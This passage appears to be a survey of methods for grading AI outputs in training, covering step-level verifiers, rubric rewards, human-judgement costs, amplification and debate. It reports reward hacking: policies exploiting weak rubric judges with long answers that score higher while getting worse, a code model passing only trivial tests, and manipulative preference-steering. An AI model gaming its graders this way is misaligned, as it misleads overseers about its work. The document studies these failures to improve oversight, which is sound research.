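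Automatic labels improved greatly when two imperfect methods had to agree. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuation method and a language model located the first mistake at the same step, which removed about 60% of the data. A small reward model trained on the remaining data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on the human labels. But o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, scored 87.9 when simply asked to check the steps.

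### Verifiers that reason before they score

The reward models in these experiments read a step and immediately gave it a score. Newer verifiers first write out their reasoning, perhaps redoing the subtraction in step 3, and then give a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge". The written reasoning lets a person see why the verifier rejected a step, and the developer can get a more careful check by letting the verifier write more.

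Training a verifier to reason in writing about each step also greatly reduces the number of human labels needed. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, asked a reasoning model to check solutions from OpenAI's dataset. They trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 written checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label, using about 8,000 step labels in total. An ordinary step-level reward model built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels scored up to 8 points lower than ThinkPRM on ProcessBench.

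Here, people's labels are used only to filter out checks that reach the wrong verdict. The base model can already reason about mathematics, so it doesn't need the labels to learn what a mistake looks like. The checks still have to be filtered by their verdicts on individual steps. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept every check that was right about the final answer, they got nearly twice as many examples but a substantially worse verifier.

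ThinkPRM also beat the ordinary reward model outside mathematics, by 8 percentage points on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). Khalifa and colleagues found that once the verifier had judged one step wrong, it became more likely to reject later ones, even though the method treats the steps as separate judgements.

Other researchers use no human step labels in training. The verifier in *ScalePRM* (2025) uses its own reasoning to judge each step, without seeing the correct answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for predicting whether the final answer is correct, and the verifier also gets better at checking steps. That should work where wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer, as Uesato and colleagues found with grade-school mathematics. If bad reasoning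 often ends in a good result, this training rewards the verifier less for detecting it.

Researchers still need people to find out whether these verifiers work. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses human labels to distinguish blaming the wrong step from rejecting a step in an entirely correct solution. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest step-level reward models scored only 0.35 to 0.60 out of 1 on Hard2Verify, a set of long, open-ended mathematical solutions labelled by people.

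### Why checking final answers took over

While step-level graders were improving, developers found that they could often train models without them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using automatic checks instead. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, the model must put its answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule can check it. For programming problems, the developers run the model's program on test cases.

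DeepSeek used the same approach to train its reasoning model R1, after trying step-level reward models and abandoning them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking and needs retraining as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of this need for retraining. After they trained a policy with their step-level rewards, using the same reward model to choose among its answers on MATH worked slightly worse than a majority vote.

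Long reasoning makes the first problem worse. A model may try an approach, find that it fails and go back. A grader who stops at the first mistake would reject the attempt, even if the model found its own error two lines later. Grading only the final answer does not penalise the model for exploring.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and step-level rewards. An outcome reward is reliable when the check is trustworthy, but it is sparse and does not show which steps helped. A step-level reward is more detailed, but it comes from a model that can be biased or exploited. With enough computing power, a developer can make up for the sparse signal by generating more attempts, without more human labour. More attempts do not make a biased reward model trustworthy, and they give the policy more chances to exploit it.

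Correct answers still do not guarantee sound reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), training four models on outcomes alone made their predictions more accurate but their reasoning worse, much as in the 2022 experiment. The paper proposes also rewarding intermediate claims, but only those that a program can check against known facts. An automatic outcome check can also be too weak. Wen and colleagues' programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests.

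### Steps that no program can check

Much of the work that people need help grading has neither a known final answer nor steps that a program can verify. In the example of the company records, one step might be that a certain memo triggered a duty to disclose. Because there is no answer key, a developer can't label that step by counting how many continuations from it reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with AI agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

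Step-level graders from mathematics may not help much here. *GRACE* (2026) cites evidence that they struggle with reasoning about texts, where mistakes concern meaning and are often ambiguous. Its method instead checks whether each step is faithful to a given document. A lawyer could judge the step about the memo in the same way, by reading the memo and the statute. This needs an expert, but takes far less of the expert's time than reading the full record would. For work that doesn't divide into steps, developers can use a rubric.

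Grading each step also requires people to recognise good steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where anyone can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. People may also mark down steps that are good but unfamiliar, as they might have with AlphaGo's move 37.

On the other hand, step-level grading can remove an incentive to manipulate people. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, because that raises later ratings. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no reward for an action's effect on later ratings. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant could still influence preferences this way, but training no longer selects for it. This holds only if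 graders judge the action itself and are not swayed by its outcome. Graders also see only the steps a model writes down, which may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

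## Grading against a list or tree of criteria

A rubric is a list or tree of criteria for grading an output, usually with a weight on each. An expert writes the criteria, a language model judges whether the output meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The work doesn't have to divide into steps or have a single correct answer, but the expert has to know in advance what separates a good output from a bad one.

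### How a rubric becomes a score

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative points. Dividing by the total positive points gives a perfect output a score of 1, however long the rubric is.

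Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. The criteria and points in this table are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Lists warning signs | 6 | 0 | 6 |
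| Gives advice on feeding and fluids | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses calm, plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 32 positive points | 14/32 = 0.44 | 22/32 = 0.69 |

Answer B scores much higher, although it leaves out the only advice that could save the baby's life. Even if it also recommended aspirin, it would tie with answer A.

An expert who foresees this can also deduct points for the omission. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding badly. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help at once and deducts 10 for failing to. An answer that earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but never mentioned calling for help had a negative total, which the scoring rule raises to 0. In another example in the paper, the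 rubric has no such penalty, and an answer that misses an emergency referral still scores 0.5. A 10-point penalty in the fever example would reduce answer B's score to 0.38, just below answer A's.

### PaperBench: a tree of small requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade a much larger piece of work. An AI agent receives a machine learning paper and must replicate its experiments, writing all the code from scratch. The OpenAI researchers then run the code on a fresh machine and grade the result.

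Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level has a requirement for each contribution, and the splitting continues until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only the lowest requirements, the leaves, and marks each one pass or fail. Every other requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch has a quarter of the weight at the top, and a leaf directly below it has a fifth of the branch's weight, that leaf is worth 5% of the final score.

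The 20 rubrics, one per paper, have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work, spread over several weeks.

Only 566 of the leaves, about 7%, check whether the results match the paper's. The rest check whether the agent wrote the right code or ran the right experiment, so that partial progress earns partial credit. The result leaves may account for more than 7% of the score, but an agent can still earn points without reproducing any findings. On a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code, without running it, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test.

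### HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria, an average of 185 each. At five minutes per criterion, that would take about 4,000 hours. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, one criterion adds 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

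| | PaperBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to grade | Replications of 20 papers | Replies in 5,000 conversations |
| Criteria | 8,316 | 48,562 |
| Who wrote them | Research engineers with the papers' authors | 262 physicians |
| Effort to write them | Many tens of hours per paper | About 185 criteria per physician |
| Agreement between judge and people (F1) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Agreement among people (F1) | Not measured | 0.68 |
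| Grading one output | $66 with a model, about $1,200 with an expert | 10–20 calls to a judge model |

An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and random guessing scored 0.49 on PaperBench. Starace and colleagues treated their own grading of five replications as correct, so the 0.83 doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree. Their estimate of an expert's cost assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour, which looks low because they also report that grading by hand took tens of hours per paper. The $66 was for o3-mini. The larger o1 cost $830, and its F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.84.

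The HealthBench figures come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which repeated OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 graded examples. *MeditronFO* (2026) found nearly the same with a different judge, which scored 0.70 against the physicians' 0.67. Physicians disagree with one another so often that matching them is a modest standard. The labels in the *MeditronFO* comparison also cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, 34 criteria that physicians agreed were important and that recur across conversations, so they don't test the judge on the thousands of criteria each written for a single conversation.

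Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are clear. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* checked GPT-4.1's grading on 197 items from a test based on HealthBench, after discarding five with conflicting rubrics. Two physicians agreed with each other almost perfectly, and GPT-4.1 matched the final human verdict on 95.9% of the items.

A rubric also shows where an output lost points. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, the summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. For some questions, physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained it.

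Physicians writing without AI do badly on HealthBench. They scored 0.13 in OpenAI's results, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test. Physicians who could start from replies by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. The models may have given better advice, but busy doctors also write less, and longer replies are likely to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 questions from clinicians, has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses for this reason.

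### From tests to training rewards

Automatic checks of final answers work well for training on mathematics and code, but medical advice has no single answer to check. In 2025, researchers began using rubric scores as the reward instead. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, the judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

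In *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues compared this with asking a judge for an overall score. They trained the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In every version, the judge gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The versions differed only in what the judge saw alongside the answer.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
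|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but so did a reference answer, and the best rubric improved on the reference answer by only about four points. The comparison doesn't show that adding up separate verdicts is better than giving an overall mark, because the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one mark. In the paper's main experiments, giving one mark in this way did better overall than a weighted sum. The weights made little difference. The score was 38.8% when the rubrics had no labels such as "essential" and "optional", and 37.2% when they did.

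HealthBench favoured training on rubrics because it also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. In the main experiments, training on rubrics beat using a plain overall mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but only by up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which can be graded without a rubric.

Later work changed how developers write and apply the rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports, using rubrics that changed during training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) reduced the work of judging by predicting how difficult and informative each criterion would be and judging only half of them. Across four datasets, the trained model's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training, where every criterion was judged.

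### When the policy meets more criteria and the work gets worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), which shares several authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, reports a serious problem with the earlier paper's method. The researchers trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge, and then had three frontier models check the results.

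Much of the apparent progress under the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, was false. Early in medical training, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The judge typically gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. With the strong judge, the frontier models rejected only 15% to 21% of newly met medical criteria, and the rate didn't rise during training.

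However, a better judge solved only part of the problem. When the frontier models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they chose the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

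The rubrics' content probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. An incomplete split causes the same problem here as in the fantasy novel example.

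*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

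The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

They propose grouping related criteria and awarding points for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, the expert could group emergency care with the warning signs, so answer B would earn nothing for either. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which is consistent with the experiments by Gunjal and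 colleagues, where using a single mark had an advantage. Shortening the answers barely helped.

The weighted sum therefore explains only part of the damage. The full method, with groups and failure conditions, reached only 36.8 on the consensus criteria, far below the untrained model. The untrained model scored high partly because it gave cautious answers that omit most of what the conversation-specific criteria require. The harm also depends on the subject. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. The judges in both this study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues were models, so physicians have yet to confirm the size of the decline.

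*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images, under which one confirmed serious fault cancels all other credit. This rule would give answer B a score of 0 if the expert had listed the missing advice as a serious fault. It also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because one false alarm can reduce a good answer's score to 0.

Developers can watch for some of these problems during training. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to questions unlike those used in training, using both the training judge and a stronger one. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. But if both judges use the same rubric, both can give a high score to an answer with a fault that the rubric omits.

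### An agent that writes and applies its own rubrics

AI agents that split up their own tasks create subtasks that no expert has seen, so nobody can write the criteria beforehand. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, from October 2026, trains the agent to write them. When it delegates a subtask to another copy of itself, it first writes a short list of weighted criteria. It can't change the list after the copy starts work, which prevents it from fitting the criteria to the result. The same model then scores the attempt:

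$$s = g \sum_j w_j\, c_j$$

The weights add up to 1, and each $c_j$ ranges from 0 to 1. The factor $g$ is 1 if the model judges that the copy completed the subtask and 0 otherwise, so an attempt judged unfinished scores 0.

The obvious way to train the rubrics would be to reward the agent for its success on the whole task. But one set of parameters both writes the rubrics and does the work, so the agent could learn to write easy criteria and then meet them. The researchers instead run several attempts at the same subtask and get a verdict on each from outside the agent. For every pair with a successful attempt $i$ and a failed attempt $j$, the penalty is

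$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

The penalty is zero only if the rubric scores the success above the failure by at least a margin $\delta$. With a margin of 0.1, a rubric that gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.2. The agent gets a separate reward for useful delegation. If the whole task succeeds, each decision to delegate gets credit for the share of the tree's leaf tasks that it led to.

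The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model in two simulated environments. In TextCraft-Synth, agents craft items from recipes, and in TextWorld-Sync, they coordinate work that depends on shared resources. In the comparison method, Recursive Agent Optimization, an outside checker determines whether each subtask succeeded, and its result is used directly as the reward.

| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
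|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, without training the rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubric scores, with trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained rubrics and the reward for delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Training the rubrics made the largest difference on TextWorld-Sync, where untrained rubrics were no better than the outside checker's verdicts. Rewarding rubrics for spreading scores widely, a technique from earlier work, does not ensure that they rank successes above failures, and adding this reward reduced success on TextCraft-Synth from 74.8% to 65.8%.

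The full method also needed less outside supervision. On TextWorld-Sync, calls to an outside language model fell from about 148,000 to 36,000, a factor of 4.1. On TextCraft-Synth, calls to the program that checks subtasks fell by a factor of 2.1.

The agent still depends on a program to check whether each whole task succeeded, and on a program or another model to judge the attempts used to train the rubrics. The researchers also have to copy the environment at the point of delegation so that the agent can attempt the same subtask several times. This is easy in a simulated game, but hard for a negotiation or a laboratory experiment. No person graded any of the work, so the savings are in computation, not human judgements. To use the method where only people can judge success, a developer would need their verdicts on repeated attempts at many small subtasks, as well as on the whole task.

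### From grading outputs to specifying them

With a written rubric, experts do most of their work before grading starts. This is worthwhile when many outputs share a rubric. Suppose a PaperBench rubric takes 50 hours to write, which would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour. Using a model judge instead of an expert saves about $1,130 per submission, so the savings exceed the cost of the rubric by the fifth submission.

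Training usually needs many prompts, each with its own rubric. The medical dataset by Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 prompts. Even at half an hour each, experts would need 10,000 hours to write the rubrics, so the researchers had a model write them from reference answers. These rubrics worked about as well as those written by physicians, so experts may be able to provide good answers instead of criteria. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revise rubrics drafted by a model, and the researchers turn the revisions into general principles that a model can use to write criteria for new questions.

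Starace and colleagues found that models in 2025 could not write reliable PaperBench rubrics on their own, and that people struggled to review such complex drafts. They also found it hard to train others to write rubrics to their standard. They expect better judges to reduce this work, because a reliable judge can grade broader requirements, which need less splitting.

The specification also has to be revised after training begins. Criteria written months earlier cover only the faults their writers anticipated, and an expert who reads the policy's outputs can notice new kinds. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of anticipating faults is why the ones listed in their model-written rubrics made no difference to the results. To keep a rubric useful, people have to keep reading some of the outputs without the rubric in front of them and add whatever it missed.

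Criteria are harder to write for work that the experts could not do themselves. PaperBench wrote its rubrics with people who had already done the research. For a question that nobody has answered, an expert could still require working code, suitable controls and honest reporting of failed experiments, but could not list the findings that a correct answer should contain.

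## How many human judgements are needed, and what they cost

Unlike rubrics, most ways of splitting the grading need fresh human judgements about each output. The cost of grading one output is then

$$C = \sum_{\ell} n_\ell \, t_\ell \, w_\ell + M$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the number of human judgements at level $\ell$ of the tree, $t_\ell$ is the time each one takes, $w_\ell$ is the graders' hourly wage, and $M$ is the cost of running the assistants. The cost of a training run is this amount times the number of outputs that people grade, plus one-off costs such as writing criteria and teaching graders to apply them.

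### An illustrative budget

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training a model to write contracts, each with 100 clauses in 10 sections. An experienced lawyer who earns $200 an hour could read and grade a whole contract in 10 hours, for $2,000. The developer instead splits the grading between paralegals, junior lawyers and the experienced lawyer.

| Judgement | Number | Time for each | Hourly wage | Cost |
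|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this clause sound? | 100 | 3 minutes | $40 | $200 |
| Do the clauses in this section fit together? | 10 | 6 minutes | $100 | $100 |
| Does the contract do what the client wants? | 1 | 30 minutes | $200 | $100 |
| Assistant that summarises the findings | – | – | – | $20 |
| **Total** | 111 | 6.5 hours in all | – | $420 |

The split reduces the cost by 79% but human time by only 35%, so most of the saving comes from using cheaper graders. Having the experienced lawyer make all 111 judgements would cost $1,320. The saving also depends on the clauses making sense on their own, because a clause full of terms defined elsewhere takes longer to check. If each clause took 27 minutes, the split would cost slightly more than having the lawyer read the whole contract.

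### How the tree grows, and when a sample is enough

The contract is a tree with 10 branches at each of two levels. If each clause rested on 10 facts, and each fact on 10 documents, the tree would have four levels. A tree with $q$ branches at every node and $d$ levels below the top has $q^d$ leaves. The table assumes 10 branches at every node and three minutes for each leaf.

| Levels below the top | Leaves | Judgements if people grade every node | Time for the leaves |
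|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 111 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 500 hours |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | 50,000 hours |

The tree grows this fast only if each new level adds new material. A fixed text is less of a problem because a novel twice as long has about twice as many passages, however many levels the developer builds on top of them.

People can avoid most of the work by judging only a sample. In the book summarisation experiment, labellers worked on one task at a time from a tree of tasks, and the model's training carried over to tasks the labellers never saw. A random sample gives a good estimate of average quality but can easily miss a single serious flaw. If one of a contract's 100 clauses would ruin the client, a grader has to read 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

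Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when checking a sample is enough. In their example, an AI agent doing social science research has to show that most published papers support a statistical assumption. Suppose it says that two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, the agent must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the papers it cites as support. Checking one of the cited papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the error. But if the agent says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one wrongly counted paper is enough to remove the majority, and a checker might have to read all 50 to find it.

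Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, $\rho$, called fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. When a claim needs every one of its parts to be true, $\rho$ equals the number of parts. Their protocol uses it in three steps:

1. One model splits a claim into parts and gives an answer for each.
2. An opposing model calculates $\rho$. If it is above an agreed limit, the first model loses for relying on too fragile an argument. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with higher odds for parts that matter more to the result.
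3. The models repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a leaf, which a person judges.

If the original claim is false, each run has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of exposing it. With 99 parts at each of three levels, the tree has 970,299 leaves. If $\rho$ is 4, about 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, and each run needs at most one human judgement. The opponent only has to work out how much the result depends on each part, not which part is false.

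Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$ for any method that treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers to questions but has no access to how they reached them. In the contract example, if one bad clause is fatal, $\rho$ is 10 at each level and $\rho^d$ is 100, the full number of clauses, so such a method may save little human effort.

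Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, get a similar saving without an opposing model. They consider work whose result stays the same even if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it is wrong. To change the result, a dishonest model has to falsify more than that share, so random checks will soon find a false judgement. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. Their most efficient protocol for this setting needs a number of human answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, if the dishonest model has limited computing power. Much of the difficulty is making the model commit to its questions and answers in advance, because it could otherwise adjust them to fit the checks.

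Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make fragile work more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking three people would cost three times as much as asking one, which would offset some of the saving.

### Iterated amplification and its toy tasks

Developers can also avoid working through a whole tree by training on one level of splitting at a time. This is the idea behind iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested on five toy tasks. A person who faces a hard question asks a model, $X$, several easier ones and combines the replies into an answer. $X$ then learns to give that answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions. Four processes run in parallel:

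1. The person answers a sample of questions with $X$'s help, and the system records each subquestion they ask and each final answer they give.
2. Another model, $H'$, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions.
3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to reproduce the answers from step 3 without asking any subquestions.

Only step 1 uses human time, and $X$ trains on the answers from step 3. But the person can't stop after the first few examples, because $X$'s replies change as it improves, and $H'$ has to learn how the person would respond to the new ones.

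At first, $X$ answers at random, so it is no help to the person. The person can still answer the simplest questions alone, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. The person can then use $X$'s answers to handle slightly harder questions. $X$ learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating the work of an enormous team of people who split questions among themselves, although nobody ever assembles that team or works through its whole tree of questions.

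In one of the toy tasks, a fixed shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question might be where an item ends up after 13 shuffles. The person would ask $X$ where the item is after 6 shuffles, ask where an item in that position goes after another 6, and look up where the last shuffle moves it. If $X$ can already answer correctly for 6 shuffles, this gives the correct answer for 13, which $X$ can learn from.

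No person took part in the experiment. A program split each question by fixed rules in place of the human. The paper's appendix reports how often the researchers called this program.

| Task | Typical question | How the program split it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is this item after 13 shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable, which is defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
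| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all binary strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

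Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples to learn these tasks. Amplification learned them with at most a modest increase in training steps, but used about twice as much computation per question because each training answer required 3 to 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$.

If a person had done the program's job at one call a minute, the most demanding task would have taken 400 hours. Writing 10 million answers at the same speed would take about 167,000 hours.

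The difference is so large partly because the program's rules already contained a good method for each task. A model that sees only answers has to discover how to find a path through a network, whereas $H'$ had to learn a few lines of instructions. The program also never made a mistake, and whenever it looked up a basic fact, such as the result of a single shuffle, it got the right answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to split questions from relatively few examples when someone already knows how to split them. It does not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

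They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples than the toy tasks. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system might ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each, then decide how much risk is acceptable. Imitating that value judgement is harder than learning to add two numbers. A current language model would start with far more knowledge of how people reason than the models of 2018 did, which might reduce the number of examples needed, but we can't estimate by how much from the toy tasks.

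### Debate and the bounds on human checking

Random checks waste effort if a model can locate the flaw. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models compete to convince a human judge. One defends an answer and the other attacks it. In the contract example, the attacker might dispute section 5. If the defender argues that all ten clauses in that section are sound, the attacker disputes clause 47. The lawyer reads that clause and decides who wins. In a tree with 10 branches at each of six levels, six such choices lead to one of the million leaves, and the person judges only that leaf.

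*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the work is. In its simplest protocol, one model writes out every step of its work, a second model points to a step that it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. Another version avoids the need to read the full record. The first model states what it had worked out by the halfway point, and the second model says which half contains the error. They repeat this with that half until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for work with a million steps.

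People take part only during training, as judges. When a debater needs a human judgement of a step, it predicts that judgement itself, so longer work does not require more human judgements. After training, the developer trusts an answer unless the opponent objects to it.

This result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. A model reviews the literature and excludes one study, predicting that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes this prediction, the developer asks a number of people, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

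The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in those judgements. If each judgement's probability shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final result can shift by up to $K$ points. For a contract that is sound only if all 100 clauses are, $K$ can be about 100, and the protocol would then need roughly 10,000 times as many judgements as when $K$ is 1.

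The number of human answers is constant only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the work, and it can still be large. With $K = 1$, the values in the published protocol require about 20 million human answers about one disputed step. Those values are there to make the proof work, so a practical version could probably use far fewer answers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* makes other demanding assumptions. The model has to lay out its reasoning in steps that people could in principle have checked in full, and both debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately. The proof also covers random variation in people's answers but not questions that people consistently get wrong. Li and colleagues add that saving human time can require a huge amount of computation. For a general tree, the protocol needs only one human judgement, but the debaters may have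 to work through all $q^d$ leaves. This reduces the human part of the cost formula and increases $M$.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort more finely, by the number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) the judge has to read from the debate and the original input to reach the right verdict. They call the smallest possible number the debate query complexity.

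Their main protocol treats the work as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the attacker points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location the attacker gives, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a circuit with $s$ operations, and then checks three entries: the result of that operation and its two inputs. The total is at most

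$$\log_2 s + 3$$

For a million operations, this comes to about 23 bits. The judge cannot do much better. With $\ell$ adaptive yes-or-no queries, a verdict can depend on fewer than $2^\ell$ entries, so if all $n$ bits of the input matter, the judge needs at least about $\log_2 n$ queries. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits is this lower limit. The actual number also grows, very slowly, with the size of the computation. Letting the judge choose queries at random lowers the limit by at most three queries.

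Reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for essentially every problem in PSPACE, the class that one version of recursive reward modelling can also solve in theory. This is consistent with the constant number of judgements in the 2023 paper, because in both cases the person assesses one small step. Most of the 23 bits give the location of the disputed step, which takes no judgement to read.

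The 2026 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With limited power, an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need so few queries, and how questions about human values would change that number. Debate can work with very few human judgements in theory, but these proofs do not establish how many a real model would need.

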